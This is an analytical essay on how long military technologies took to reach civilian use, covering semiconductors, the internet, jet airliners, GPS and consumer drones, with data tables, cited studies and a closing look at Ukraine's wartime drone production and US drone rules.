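| Year | All US semiconductor shipments | Shipments to federal government | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
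| 1955 | $40 million | $15 million | 38% |
| 1960 | $542 million | $258 million | 48% |
| 1965 | $884 million | $247 million | 28% |
| 1970 | $1,337 million | $275 million | 21% |
| 1973 | $3,458 million | $201 million | 6% |
| 1977 | $4,583 million | $536 million | 12% |

The lower figure seems safer because it belongs to a yearly series and already includes chips for defence, nuclear, intelligence and space equipment. On either figure, the military was a very important customer in 1960 and a minor one by the mid-1970s. Its share fell because federal purchases only roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, while total shipments grew more than eightfold.

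As its share fell, the military lost much of its influence over design. In the 1950s it wanted transistors that worked across a wider range of temperatures than those made of germanium, the usual material at the time. That was a major source of demand for silicon, which later became the standard material for chips. By the 1970s, commercial manufacturers had less reason to meet such requests. Military chips had to withstand radiation and pass special reliability checks, and manufacturers had to keep supplying the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Military orders were also harder to predict.

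In 1979 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for its own use. Its cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988. By then, Mowery notes, technology often flowed from civilian to military uses. *The Federal Government Role in the Development of the American Software Industry* (Langlois and Mowery, 1995) describes a similar reversal in software as military and commercial needs diverged.

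The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, began as a civilian technology. Intel introduced its first one in 1971, having originally developed it for a Japanese calculator manufacturer, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. The microprocessor made the personal computer possible, and anyone relying on military adoption to predict civilian use would have missed it.

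### The internet

ARPANET began as a way to save money. ARPA (now DARPA) was paying for expensive computers at many research sites and wanted researchers at one site to be able to use the computers at another. The popular belief that ARPA built the network to survive a nuclear war probably comes from the work of Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. Baran did have that aim when he helped develop packet switching, which breaks a message into small pieces that travel separately and are reassembled on arrival.

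ARPA awarded the main contract in December 1968 to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an engineering firm in Massachusetts. The first site, at the University of California, Los Angeles, went online in September 1969. Researchers tried sharing computers, but other uses proved more popular. In 1972 Ray Tomlinson of BBN adapted an existing mail program to work over the network. The National Research Council called e-mail "an instant hit".

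Ruttan writes that neither the Defense Department nor the design team expected personal and commercial e-mail to become the network's main use. They had expected people to send data and collaborate on research. However, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who each ran ARPA's computing office, published an essay in 1968 about computers as a means of communication.

It is hard to say when the military adopted ARPANET. Three of the first four sites were universities and the fourth was a research institute, so the early users were mostly civilians with military funding. The Defense Communications Agency took over its operation in 1975, and in 1982 the Defense Department decided to move operational military traffic to a separate, encrypted network called MILNET. If adoption means routine use, 1982 is a better date than 1969. Defense Media Network dates the first commercial e-mail service on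 the internet to 1989, so the lag between military and commercial use would be seven years instead of twenty.

Still, about 25 years passed between the first ARPANET site and the move to private operation in 1995. For much of that time, few people had a computer to connect. Personal computers and office networks spread in the 1980s, and according to *NSF Shapes the Internet's Evolution*, the number of computers on the internet grew from 2,000 in 1985 to more than 2 million in 1993. Engineers also needed common rules for joining networks that worked differently. Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf began designing these rules, called TCP/IP, in 1973, but ARPANET did not switch to them until 1983.

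The companies best placed to sell such a network showed little interest. Taylor recalled that some Bell Laboratories engineers said in 1967 that packet switching would not work. IBM and other computer makers sold their own networking systems, and by the late 1980s IBM's brought in several billion dollars a year. An open network that anyone could join would have competed with it.

Government rules kept out many of the people who did want to join. Only ARPA's contractors could use ARPANET. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, began building a larger network for universities, NSFNET, but it banned commercial traffic. Mowery and Simcoe's *Is the Internet a U.S. Invention?* dates the formal end of that ban to 1991, while the National Research Council says the last commercial restrictions ended in April 1995. As a useful side effect, the ban encouraged companies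 to build private networks for business customers.

Ordinary users also needed an easier way to find things on the internet. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau released the World Wide Web in 1991 at CERN, a European physics laboratory. In 1993 a free browser called Mosaic made the Web simple to use, and web traffic grew more than 3,000-fold that year. Neither the Web nor Mosaic came from a military laboratory, and without them the internet might have remained mainly a tool for academics and businesses for some years.

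Civilians were also building their own networks. Britain's National Physical Laboratory had a small packet-switched network before ARPANET, and a French government network called Cyclades started in 1972. Both struggled to get funding, and Cyclades closed in 1978. Mowery and Simcoe conclude that the United States pulled ahead because ARPANET had generous public funding and connected many institutions, not because it came first. In the United States, CompuServe launched a commercial message service for personal computers in 1979, and by the mid-1980s hundreds of thousands of IBM employees used the company's own network for e-mail and file transfers. Electronic messages would probably have reached civilians without ARPANET, though perhaps on many separate networks.

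### Forecasting from 1955 and 1975

A forecaster in 1955 who predicted civilian use of computers from military use would have been right, but the military evidence added little by then because civilian use had already begun. The Census Bureau and Lyons had been using computers for about four years, and IBM had announced the 650. Military evidence would have been more useful in the late 1940s, when many experts expected almost no civilian demand. Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's early computers, thought there would never be enough work for more than one or two machines like Eckert and Mauchly's. The founders of Engineering Research Associates, which supplied codebreaking equipment to the Navy, asked seventeen companies for money, and all of them declined.

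The forecaster would have had more trouble predicting how civilians would use computers. The armed forces wanted them for firing tables, codebreaking, weapons design and air defence, while businesses wanted them mainly for accounts, payrolls and other records. Military buyers also favoured large, fast machines, but the 1401 sold in the thousands because it was small and cheap.

A forecaster who followed military contracts would have picked the wrong computer company in 1952, but might have picked the right one by 1955, when IBM was working on SAGE. In 1952 the leading company was Engineering Research Associates, which had made about 80% by value of the computers sold in the United States up to then. It built machines to order, had little contact with commercial customers, and made only one copy of the civilian version of Atlas.

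By 1975 the forecaster would have seen what looked like a steady six-year lag, from ENIAC to UNIVAC and from SAGE to SABRE. Adding six years to ARPANET's start in 1969 gives 1975, when BBN opened Telenet, a commercial packet-switched network. But Telenet mainly sold data connections to organisations, and the public did not start using the internet in large numbers for another twenty years. The six-year lag also depends on which earlier computer is chosen as the starting point, since UNIVAC came eight years after Colossus but only one year after SEAC.

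The NSF, CERN and companies that were small or did not yet exist, such as America Online, did much of the work of bringing the network to the public. The forecaster would probably also have expected AT&T or IBM to do it. Military purchases would have been little help in predicting the personal computer, since the federal government bought only 8% of semiconductor shipments in 1975 and the microprocessor had come from the calculator business.

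Ruttan says that in the mid-1970s he would have missed both the internet and AI research. Few others were watching the internet. ARPANET was not secret, but Rosenzweig (1998) found that the *New York Times* mentioned the internet only once before 1988. The best clue available in 1975 was that researchers had been using ARPANET to e-mail each other for three years, although ARPA had built it for something else.

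## Jet engines and satellite navigation

The jet engine is a simpler case than the computer, because air forces clearly flew jets years before airlines did. With the Global Positioning System (GPS), civilian surveyors were using it several years before most soldiers had a receiver, although people often describe it as another technology that the military used first.

### The first jets

Private money paid for much of the earliest work on jets. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930. The British Air Ministry showed little interest, and Whittle let the patent lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee. Private investors then backed the company that ran his first engine in 1937. In Germany, the physicist Hans von Ohain took a similar idea to the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, who funded it himself. Heinkel's He 178 made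 the first jet flight on 27 August 1939. Heinkel hoped to sell jets to the German air force, so his was not really a civilian project, but a forecaster who tracked only government contracts would have noticed it late.

Governments soon took over most of the funding. The first jet fighters, Germany's Messerschmitt Me 262 and Britain's Gloster Meteor, entered service in the summer of 1944. Before the war ended, a British government committee on postwar airliners had recommended a jet. The weak form of the claim worked well here, since military jets made civilian ones look likely. The date of civilian jets' arrival was harder to predict, because airlines needed things from a jet that air forces could do without.

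Airliners needed longer-lasting engines than wartime fighters did. The Me 262's engines often lasted only 10 to 25 hours, partly because Germany was short of heat-resistant metals. An air force at war could accept that, but an airliner flying eight hours a day would have needed new engines every few days. Early jets also burned much more fuel than piston engines, which mattered more for an airliner crossing an ocean than for a fighter on a short flight. And a civil authority has to certify an airliner as safe before it can carry passengers, while an air force can decide how much risk its pilots should take.

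### The Comet

De Havilland, a British company that already made jet fighters and their engines, built the first jet airliner, the Comet. It began carrying passengers between London and Johannesburg on 2 May 1952, eight years after the first jet fighters entered service. It had only 36 seats and could not cross the Atlantic without stopping.

In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. To find out why, investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, while the two lost aircraft had made roughly 1,300 and 900. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the thin metal around openings in the cabin.

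De Havilland had tested part of a cabin for many more cycles than that, but it had already put the same part under twice the normal pressure. This had accidentally made the metal more resistant to cracking, so the test was misleading. Experience with fighters gave little warning of the problem because a fighter has a small cockpit and makes relatively few flights, while an airliner's crew may pressurise its large cabin several times a day. A redesigned Comet started flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, the same month as Boeing's 707.

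### Boeing's tanker and its airliners

Boeing's engineers began considering a jet airliner in the late 1940s but, according to Ruttan, doubted that early sales would cover its development cost. The company spent about $16 million of its own money on a prototype, which first flew in July 1954. Later that year the US Air Force ordered a tanker based on it, the KC-135, to refuel B-52 bombers in flight. The order paid for engineering that the airliner could also use, and in 1955 the Air Force allowed Boeing to build airliners alongside the tankers. The tanker entered service in 1957 and the airliner, the 707, in 1958.

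The 707 also used a civilian version of the B-52's engine, which had been in service since 1955. But airlines wanted a wider cabin than the tanker's, so Boeing had to redesign the fuselage.

Jet travel might not have come much later without the tanker order. Douglas, a rival manufacturer, had no such order, and its DC-8 entered service in September 1959, eleven months after Boeing's 707. Both aircraft used the same engine, so military research helped both. Douglas might have waited longer, though, if Boeing had not been about to take its customers. Still, the tanker seems to have helped Boeing's market position more than it sped up the arrival of jet airliners.

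The 747 owed something to a large military transport that Boeing designed but never built. Boeing lost the Air Force competition for that transport to Lockheed in 1965, and Ruttan writes that the company started from its losing design when it developed the 747. He may overstate how much carried over, since the 747 has a low wing and the proposed transport had a high one. Pratt & Whitney likewise developed the 747's engines after losing the competition to supply engines for the same transport.

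A forecaster who counted only routine military use would have missed Boeing's design, because the military never used it. The competition was the useful signal, because it showed that the Air Force thought very large jets were feasible and gave several companies a reason to work out how to make them.

Airlines sometimes got new engines before air forces did. They cared a lot about saving fuel, and a turbofan does this by sending some of its air around the engine's core. The first turbofan to enter service, Rolls-Royce's Conway, flew on airliners from 1960 and on the Royal Air Force's Victor bombers from 1962, so the lag from military to civilian use was minus two years.

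### How GPS began

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. Because the receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, every measured distance is wrong by the same amount:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

A GPS receiver has to find four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it normally needs signals from four satellites at once. When only a few satellites were in orbit, GPS worked for only part of the day. That was a serious problem for a pilot or a tank crew, but much less of one for users who could wait.

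On 17 April 1973 the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the Air Force to combine the services' competing plans for satellite navigation. He approved the resulting programme on 22 December, according to a plan by Navstar JPO (1974), the joint office that developed GPS. The first GPS satellite was launched in 1978. The designers provided a precise signal for the military and a coarser one for everyone else. Military receivers also used the coarse signal to find the precise one, so the Defense Department could not simply switch it off.

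GPS then took much longer to complete than planned. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study for the White House, describes a 1979 decision to cut $500 million, about 30%, from the programme's budget for 1981–1986. No single military service wanted to pay for a system that all of them would use, and the programme lost its funding in the budgets for 1980 to 1982 before the Secretary of Defense's office restored it. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 delayed the next generation of satellites by two years, because the shuttle was the only launch vehicle planned for them. The Defense Department declared GPS ready for civilian use in December 1993 and fully operational for military use in 1995.

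### The 1983 announcement

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, the White House said that President Reagan would make GPS available to civilian aircraft once it was operational, which it expected in 1988.

Many accounts date civilian GPS from this announcement. NATO's *Military inventions that we use every day*, for example, says GPS was limited to the US military and selected allies until 1983. The US government's list of *Major GPS Policy Documents* describes the announcement as the decision to make GPS available to civilians, and Pace and colleagues call it the first American statement on civilian use.

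Contrary to the common story, plans for civilian use of GPS date back to the April 1973 memo, which instructed the designers to consider civilian needs (Weeden, 2025). Weeden is a policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space systems. In a notice published on 7 April 1981, the Defense Department promised the coarse signal to the "worldwide civil/commercial community" once GPS was operational (McLaughlin, 1997, *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System*). The signal would be accurate to about 200 metres, and the department would review that accuracy each year. In June 1981, Beser and Parkinson were already studying for NASA how civilian helicopters could use the system (*The Application of NAVSTAR Differential GPS to Civil Helicopter Operations*, 1981).

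Weeden found no presidential directive that changed GPS policy after the airliner was lost, and former officials could not recall any specific change. He still thinks the announcement mattered. It made GPS famous, probably sped up existing plans for civil aviation, and gave officials something to cite in later arguments with the military.

Aircraft were not among the first civilian users of GPS, although Reagan's promise had been about them. The Federal Aviation Administration issued standards for GPS receivers in 1992 and approved GPS as a supplementary navigation aid in 1993. An aircraft needs the signal at all times, and its crew must know within seconds if a satellite fails. GPS had to pass certification before airlines could rely on it, much as jet airliners had.

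### Surveyors before soldiers

Surveyors could use GPS before it was finished because they did not need an immediate answer. They could leave two receivers at fixed points, wait for enough satellites to pass overhead and process the data later. Comparing the same radio waves at both receivers cancelled out most of the errors, so surveyors could measure the distance between the points to within centimetres, even though the civilian signal alone was accurate only to tens or hundreds of metres. The Macrometer, which Penn State calls the first commercial GPS receiver, did not need to decode the signal, so encryption would not have stopped people from using it.

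The FGCC (1983), a US government committee that sets standards for surveying, tested the Macrometer from 14 to 21 January 1983 and held a public demonstration on 18 January, more than seven months before the loss of the Korean airliner. *Centimeter‐Level Relative Positioning with GPS*, also from 1983, describes field results that ordinary surveying staff obtained with receivers already on sale. In Britain, Polytechnic Marine began producing a GPS receiver the same year, after three years of development, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Polytechnic XR1 GPS Receiver*.

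The date of the first sale is less certain. Avenue Calgary's *How GPS Put Calgary on the Map* says that Nortech Surveys, a Canadian firm that worked for the oil industry, ordered the first four commercial receivers from Texas Instruments in 1981. But Alberta Land Survey History's *More than a Technological Change* says that Nortech was formed in 1983, from assets that Shell Canada sold. Shell may have placed the order, or one of the dates may be wrong. Commercial receivers were available by 1983, and some buyers may have ordered them a year or two earlier.

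These early users were few and specialised. The National Geodetic Survey, the civilian agency that maintains the reference points for American maps, began GPS surveys in 1983. Projects that had taken six to twelve months now took a few weeks, according to GPS World's *They used GPS even before it was fully built*. Most private surveyors waited, because they distrusted a "black box" whose angles and distances they couldn't check, the equipment was expensive, and crews sometimes had to work in the middle of the night to get signals from four satellites. The old methods were also still cheaper for a typical small job.

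The armed forces began testing GPS receivers in 1977, but routine use came much later. The first production models reached the programme office in 1988. The National Air and Space Museum's *The GPS Revolution* reports that manufacturers made only about 1,400 of the Manpack, one of the first portable models for soldiers, between 1988 and 1993. The US Navy used GPS to locate minefields in the Persian Gulf in 1987–1988, and the Air Force used it in Panama in 1989 to correct maps that showed bridges in the wrong place. Pace and colleagues consider its role in both operations minor.

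### The Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War was the first in which large numbers of troops used GPS. The desert had few roads or landmarks, and sandstorms often hid them. The US military had so few receivers of its own that it bought about 13,000 civilian ones from Trimble and Magellan. Some units and soldiers ordered their own directly from manufacturers, according to the National Academies. Crews attached receivers to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels, sometimes with tape. Close to 90% of the GPS receivers in the war were commercial models.

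The first wide military use of GPS therefore depended on spin-on. The satellites were military, but most of the receivers came from companies that had developed them for surveyors, sailors and other civilians. The war gave those companies large orders and free publicity, though it slowed their civilian marketing while it lasted.

Civilian sales helped the military afford receivers as well. In 1975 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that 23,000 military receivers would cost about $25,000 each. It thought the price could fall to $7,000 if the military bought nearly 100,000, which would spread the fixed cost of developing special chips. By 1993 the military was paying just under $1,565 for a hand-held model. McLaughlin attributes much of the saving to civilian demand, but he does not separate its effect from that of the general fall in electronics prices,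 which must also have helped.

### When civilian sales passed military sales

American sales of GPS equipment were at first mostly military. In 1985 the Defense Department chose Rockwell Collins for a five-year receiver contract worth $450 million, an average of $90 million a year. In 1993 worldwide sales were $510 million, of which only $30 million was military, according to a survey of American manufacturers that Pace and colleagues reproduce. Car navigation and surveying accounted for $100 million each.

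Civilian sales therefore passed military sales no later than 1993, and probably not much earlier. Trimble, one of the largest suppliers, made most of its sales outside the Defense Department only after the Gulf War. The size of the civilian lead is less certain. The survey's projection for 1995 implies that civilians would spend about 17 times as much as the military, but *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), which summarizes the same study, puts the ratio at roughly 3 to 1. On either figure, civilians were spending much more than the military by the time the military declared the system fully operational.

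Civilian use of GPS developed differently in Japan than in the United States. Japanese companies treated GPS as consumer electronics, and car navigation made up about 70% of their market. Japan's construction industry was only starting to adopt GPS surveying in the mid-1990s, about ten years after the United States. Someone who correctly predicted that civilians would use GPS could still have been wrong about which civilians would use it first.

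### The end of signal degradation

GPS satellites launched from 1989 could add a deliberate error to the civilian signal, a feature called selective availability. It limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres, so that enemies could not use the signal to aim weapons precisely. The government switched it off during the Gulf War because so many American troops were carrying civilian receivers.

Civilians found a way to correct the error. A station at a known location can measure how far off the signal is and broadcast a correction, which makes nearby receivers accurate to within 10 metres. By the mid-1990s, the Coast Guard and the FAA were both building such systems, so two government agencies were spending money to correct an error that a third was introducing deliberately. In March 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would end the degradation within ten years, while the military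 developed other ways to deny GPS to enemies. The degradation ended in May 2000, which surprised many people in the government.

Weeden believes that this decision helped set off rapid commercial innovation. Five years before the decision, Pace and colleagues had expected its effect on the market to be unclear, because most buyers cared more about price than accuracy and those who needed accuracy could already get corrections. The price of car navigation hardware was falling by about 30% a year. Better accuracy surely helped drivers, since an error of 100 metres can put a car on the wrong street. But the decision came during a boom in information technology, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth came from the decision and how much from cheaper chips.

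### Engineering, policy and the length of the lag

The lag varies more for GPS than for jets, mainly because GPS served such different users.

| Military use | Civilian use | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Jet fighters, 1944 | Comet, 1952 | +8 years |
| Jet fighters, 1944 | Boeing 707, 1958 | +14 years |
| Boeing's jet tanker, 1957 | Boeing 707, 1958 | +1 year |
| GPS in the Gulf War, 1991 | Government surveyors, 1983 | −8 years |
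| GPS in the Gulf War, 1991 | FAA approval for aircraft, 1993 | +2 years |
| GPS in the Gulf War, 1991 | Popular smartphones, about 2008 | +17 years |

For jets, engineering and cost, rather than government permission, accounted for most of the lag between military and civilian use. Manufacturers had to build engines that lasted, cabins that did not crack and aircraft that airlines could fly at a profit. A forecaster could have followed that progress by tracking engine life and fuel use, and would have learned more from large bombers or tankers than from fighters.

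Government policy determined much of the delay between military and civilian use of GPS. Governments decided how quickly to pay for the satellites, how accurate the civilian signal would be and, until 1991, whether manufacturers needed a licence for most exports. Engineering also mattered, especially for consumers. A receiver that cost tens of thousands of dollars could pay for itself on a large survey, but drivers and hikers had to wait until receivers cost a few hundred.

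In 1983, Transit, an earlier satellite navigation system, would have been a better guide to civilian demand than military use of GPS. The US Navy built Transit to give its missile submarines an accurate position. The Navy coded the signals to keep others out, but released the codes under civilian pressure in 1967, two years after the system became operational. By 1983, Transit had nearly 39,000 users, only 800 of them military.

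## Drones

The word "drone" covers two kinds of machine that different people developed for different purposes. The American Predator, a military drone, flew its first missions over Bosnia in 1995. The Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small four-rotor camera drone for consumers, in January 2013. The Phantom did not descend from the Predator, so the 18 years between them are not a lag from military to civilian use.

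### From targets to the Predator

The first drones that armed forces used in large numbers were targets for gunners. In 1935, Britain introduced the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled biplane that probably gave drones their name. In the United States, the actor Reginald Denny ran a model-aircraft shop in Hollywood and then founded Radioplane, which supplied the army with thousands of target drones during the Second World War.

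In the 1960s the US Air Force put cameras in a jet-powered target drone, the Firebee, and flew more than 3,000 missions with it in the Vietnam War. In 1969 an Israeli intelligence officer, Shabtai Brill, had cameras attached to model aeroplanes from an American shop and sent them over Egyptian positions along the Suez Canal. Israel then developed purpose-built reconnaissance drones, and in 1982 it used them to find Syrian anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon. Abraham Karem, an engineer who had moved from Israel to California, designed the aircraft that led to the Predator, with early funding from DARPA. The Predator could stay in the air for about 24 hours, and its pilots could eventually fly it by satellite link from another continent.

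### From model aircraft to the Phantom

Hobbyists had flown radio-controlled aircraft for decades, but a quadcopter is too unstable for a person to fly unaided. It steers by changing the speeds of its four propellers many times a second, so it needs motion sensors and a processor to keep it level. Smartphone makers bought these parts in enormous numbers, along with small cameras and GPS receivers, and prices fell to a few dollars. Lighter batteries and better electric motors made it practical to fly for ten minutes or more.

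Hobbyists also wrote much of the software. In 2007 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, started an online community called DIY Drones, whose members developed ArduPilot, a free autopilot that anyone could modify. DJI, founded in 2006, started by selling flight controllers for model helicopters. Its Phantom drone cost $679 and arrived almost ready to fly. It used GPS to hover in one place and to fly home if it lost contact with its pilot.

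### Whether 18 years is a lag

The Phantom benefited a lot from military spending but little from military drones. GPS was a military system, and defence money had paid for much early work on chips and some on miniature motion sensors. Carmakers were also buying motion sensors for airbags in the 1990s, before phone makers needed them. Even without military drones, DJI could probably have bought the same parts at about the same prices.

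Other pairs of dates give very different lags. The US Army adopted the Raven, a drone light enough for a soldier to throw into the air, in the mid-2000s, only about eight years before the Phantom. The Raven is closer to the Phantom in size and cost than the Predator is. In Japan, Yamaha introduced an unmanned helicopter for spraying rice fields in 1987, eight years before the Predator reached Bosnia. US Customs and Border Protection began patrolling with a later version of the Predator in 2005, a direct civilian spin-off with a lag of ten years, but the agency has flown only about ten of them.

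Someone who saw the Predator in 1995 could have correctly predicted that civilians would one day use drones. But they would probably have imagined large aircraft that only a few organisations could afford, rather than cameras that people take on holiday.

### Consumer drones go to war

Ukrainian volunteers began using hobby drones against Russian-backed forces in 2014, and Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from quadcopters in Iraq a few years later. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies used DJI's Mavic drones in large numbers to find targets and direct artillery. DJI suspended sales in both countries that April, but soldiers and volunteers kept buying the drones elsewhere.

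Small attack drones came from drone racing. Racing pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, so people call these machines first-person-view (FPV) drones. Ukrainian workshops could make an attack drone for several hundred dollars by attaching explosives to a racing-style frame, using motors, radios and flight controllers that came mostly from China. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian air bases with drones running ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, 18 years after Anderson started DIY Drones. The same year, the Pentagon agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits from Auterion, a company that grew out of another open-source autopilot, which a student in Zurich started.

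Small quadcopters are a case of spin-on, the military adoption of civilian technology, at a very large scale. If their military adoption dates from 2022, when armies began to use them every day, civilian adoption came nine years earlier.

Ukraine now makes more drones than any civilian market has bought. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was producing 10 million a year and aimed to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A Ukrainian news report from November puts this year's output of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). Both figures may be too high, because they come from a country at war that is asking its allies for money.

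The defence ministry's purchases also point to rapid growth. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline overstates the rise, since 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%, and the figure covers deliveries to the ministry, not production.

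The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast that Americans would have about 1 million commercial drones and 1.9 million recreational ones by the end of 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Ukraine's claimed output for one year is more than three times that total. But an FPV attack drone usually flies once, while a civilian may use the same drone for years.

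### China's share of the civilian market

DJI dominates the civilian drone market even more than Ukraine dominates military drone production. It had about 70% of the world market in 2024 and roughly 80% of the US commercial market, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), which takes the world figure from a market research firm. China's total share is higher, since these figures cover only DJI.

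An FAA-funded study found that DJI had an even larger share in the United States. Most drones there must broadcast their identity and position by radio, and researchers collected these signals with 166 sensors at 64 sites. DJI made more than 96% of the drones they detected, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). Skydio, an American manufacturer, made slightly more than 1%. The sensors can't detect home-built drones or many FPV drones because these don't broadcast, and the 64 sites may not represent the whole country.

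On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, barred new foreign-made drone models from receiving the approval they need for sale in the United States. It cited national security, including the risk of Chinese espionage. Americans could keep flying drones they already owned. DJI challenged the decision in court and estimated it would lose $860 million if it could not sell the 25 new products it planned to launch in 2026, according to AgFunderNews' *DJI*. It expected to lose another $700 million because the FCC had set aside the approvals of 14 existing products.

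DroneXL argues that the government banned DJI, the dominant supplier, without an adequate American replacement, and says that farmers still had none months later. It accepts that data on where people fly cannot show whether DJI's drones are a security risk. Whether or not they are, security concerns were by then reducing civilians' choice of drones, and a count of spin-offs would not include this effect.

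### Rules on flying out of sight

By 2013 civilians could buy a capable drone, but American businesses could not freely use one. Congress had first told the FAA in 2012 to fit drones into ordinary airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Companies needed individual exemptions until August 2016. A general rule, Part 107, then let them fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds, normally below 400 feet, if the operator passed a test and kept the drone in sight.

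Part 107 allowed filming, surveying and roof inspections, but it ruled out most deliveries and long pipeline inspections unless the FAA granted a waiver. A drone must give way to every other aircraft, and an operator who can't see the drone usually can't see a helicopter approaching it either. To get a waiver, the operator has to show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

Most approved operators use ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft finds its position by GPS and broadcasts it, typically about once a second. A drone can receive the signal and turn away, or alert a person who steers it. But gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters may fly without broadcasting, and US law forbids the FAA from requiring some military aircraft, such as fighters, to carry the equipment. Cameras, microphones and radar can detect these aircraft, but the extra sensors add weight. The FAA generally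 doesn't let small drones broadcast on ADS-B, because so many signals could overwhelm the system that crewed aircraft rely on.

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, according to GAO. Each covers a particular operation. In November 2026, for example, the agency cleared Skyways to fly a drone from a Shell site in Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*).

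A general rule for such flights, Part 108, has been delayed. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose the rule and another 16 months to finish it. The agency missed the first deadline by almost a year, publishing its proposal on 7 August 2025. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026, but on 3 December it was still under White House review, where it had been since July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

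The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone, reversing the present rule. Exceptions would cover aircraft taking off or landing at airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. In January 2026 the FAA asked for more comments on this part of the proposal. Companies would still have work to do after the rule is finished, and industry officials in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule a starting point.

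Zipline's history suggests that regulation did much to delay drone delivery in the United States, though it wasn't the only cause. The American company began carrying blood and medical supplies by drone in Rwanda about ten years ago and later expanded to Ghana, but it started its current American home-delivery service only in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards*. A 2022 review found that its drones delivered blood in Rwanda more than an hour and a half sooner than trucks and cut losses from expired blood by 67%. Drones save less time in a Dallas suburb than in places where trucks have to use mountain roads. Zipline's first aircraft also dropped packages by parachute onto an area the size of two parking spaces, so the company had to design a new one that could hit a target the size of a garden chair.

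The FAA-funded study also suggests that many civilians had little use for flying farther. More than 92% of the flights stayed within half a nautical mile of the pilot. The rule partly explains this, but pilots did not always obey the rules. In areas where the FAA publishes altitude limits, 58% of flights exceeded them. If most pilots had wanted to fly farther, more of them probably would have.

### Deliveries, farms and inspections

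In 2013 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted drone deliveries within four to five years. Rules, technical problems and noise complaints delayed Amazon, which did not make large numbers of drone deliveries until 2026. *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026) gives company figures from August, and the Zipline total comes from *Scientific American*.

| Company | Drone deliveries | Context |
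|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Nearly 2 million in total | 1 million by May 2026; other companies fly the drones |
| Zipline | More than 2.5 million in total, worldwide | Now one every 20 seconds |
| Amazon | Hundreds of thousands in 2026 | Nearly 20 million packages a day by all methods in the US |
| DoorDash | Tens of thousands in total | More than 10 billion orders in total |

The totals overlap because Zipline makes some of Walmart's deliveries. Scientific American gives a much lower figure for Amazon, about 16,000 deliveries since 2022, but this is probably out of date. Amazon says in a company announcement that it makes thousands of drone deliveries a day from 11 American sites and plans to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026 (Greenawalt, 2026, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*).

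Drone delivery is growing quickly but is still tiny. Even if Amazon's "hundreds of thousands" meant almost a million, drones would have carried about one in 4,600 of its American packages in that period. Uber and Zipline aim to make a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029. Zipline now makes about 4,300 a day, so that rate would have to grow more than 200-fold. A truck can carry thousands of pounds on one trip, while a drone usually makes a single delivery of less than ten pounds.

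Farming has adopted drones more widely, with less publicity. DJI estimated that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, mainly for spraying and spreading. Spraying drones usually fly low over empty fields, where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone. In the United States, they still make up a very small share of the flights that the FAA-funded study detected.

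Inspection is harder to count because official figures combine it with other work. From January to November 2025, the FAA issued 688,716 authorisations through its automated system for flights in controlled airspace, 9.2% more than a year earlier. Nearly three quarters fell under Part 107, which covers inspection, surveying and filming. The United States had 481,760 certified drone pilots by November 2025, so civilian drone use was well established even though deliveries were rare.

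### Selling wartime technology to civilians

Most of the drones Ukraine makes have no obvious civilian use. A delivery drone has to fly safely over houses thousands of times, and a drone that explodes on its first flight provides little evidence that a similar design could fly that safely or that often. The sensors, software and experience behind these drones are more likely to have civilian uses than the drones themselves.

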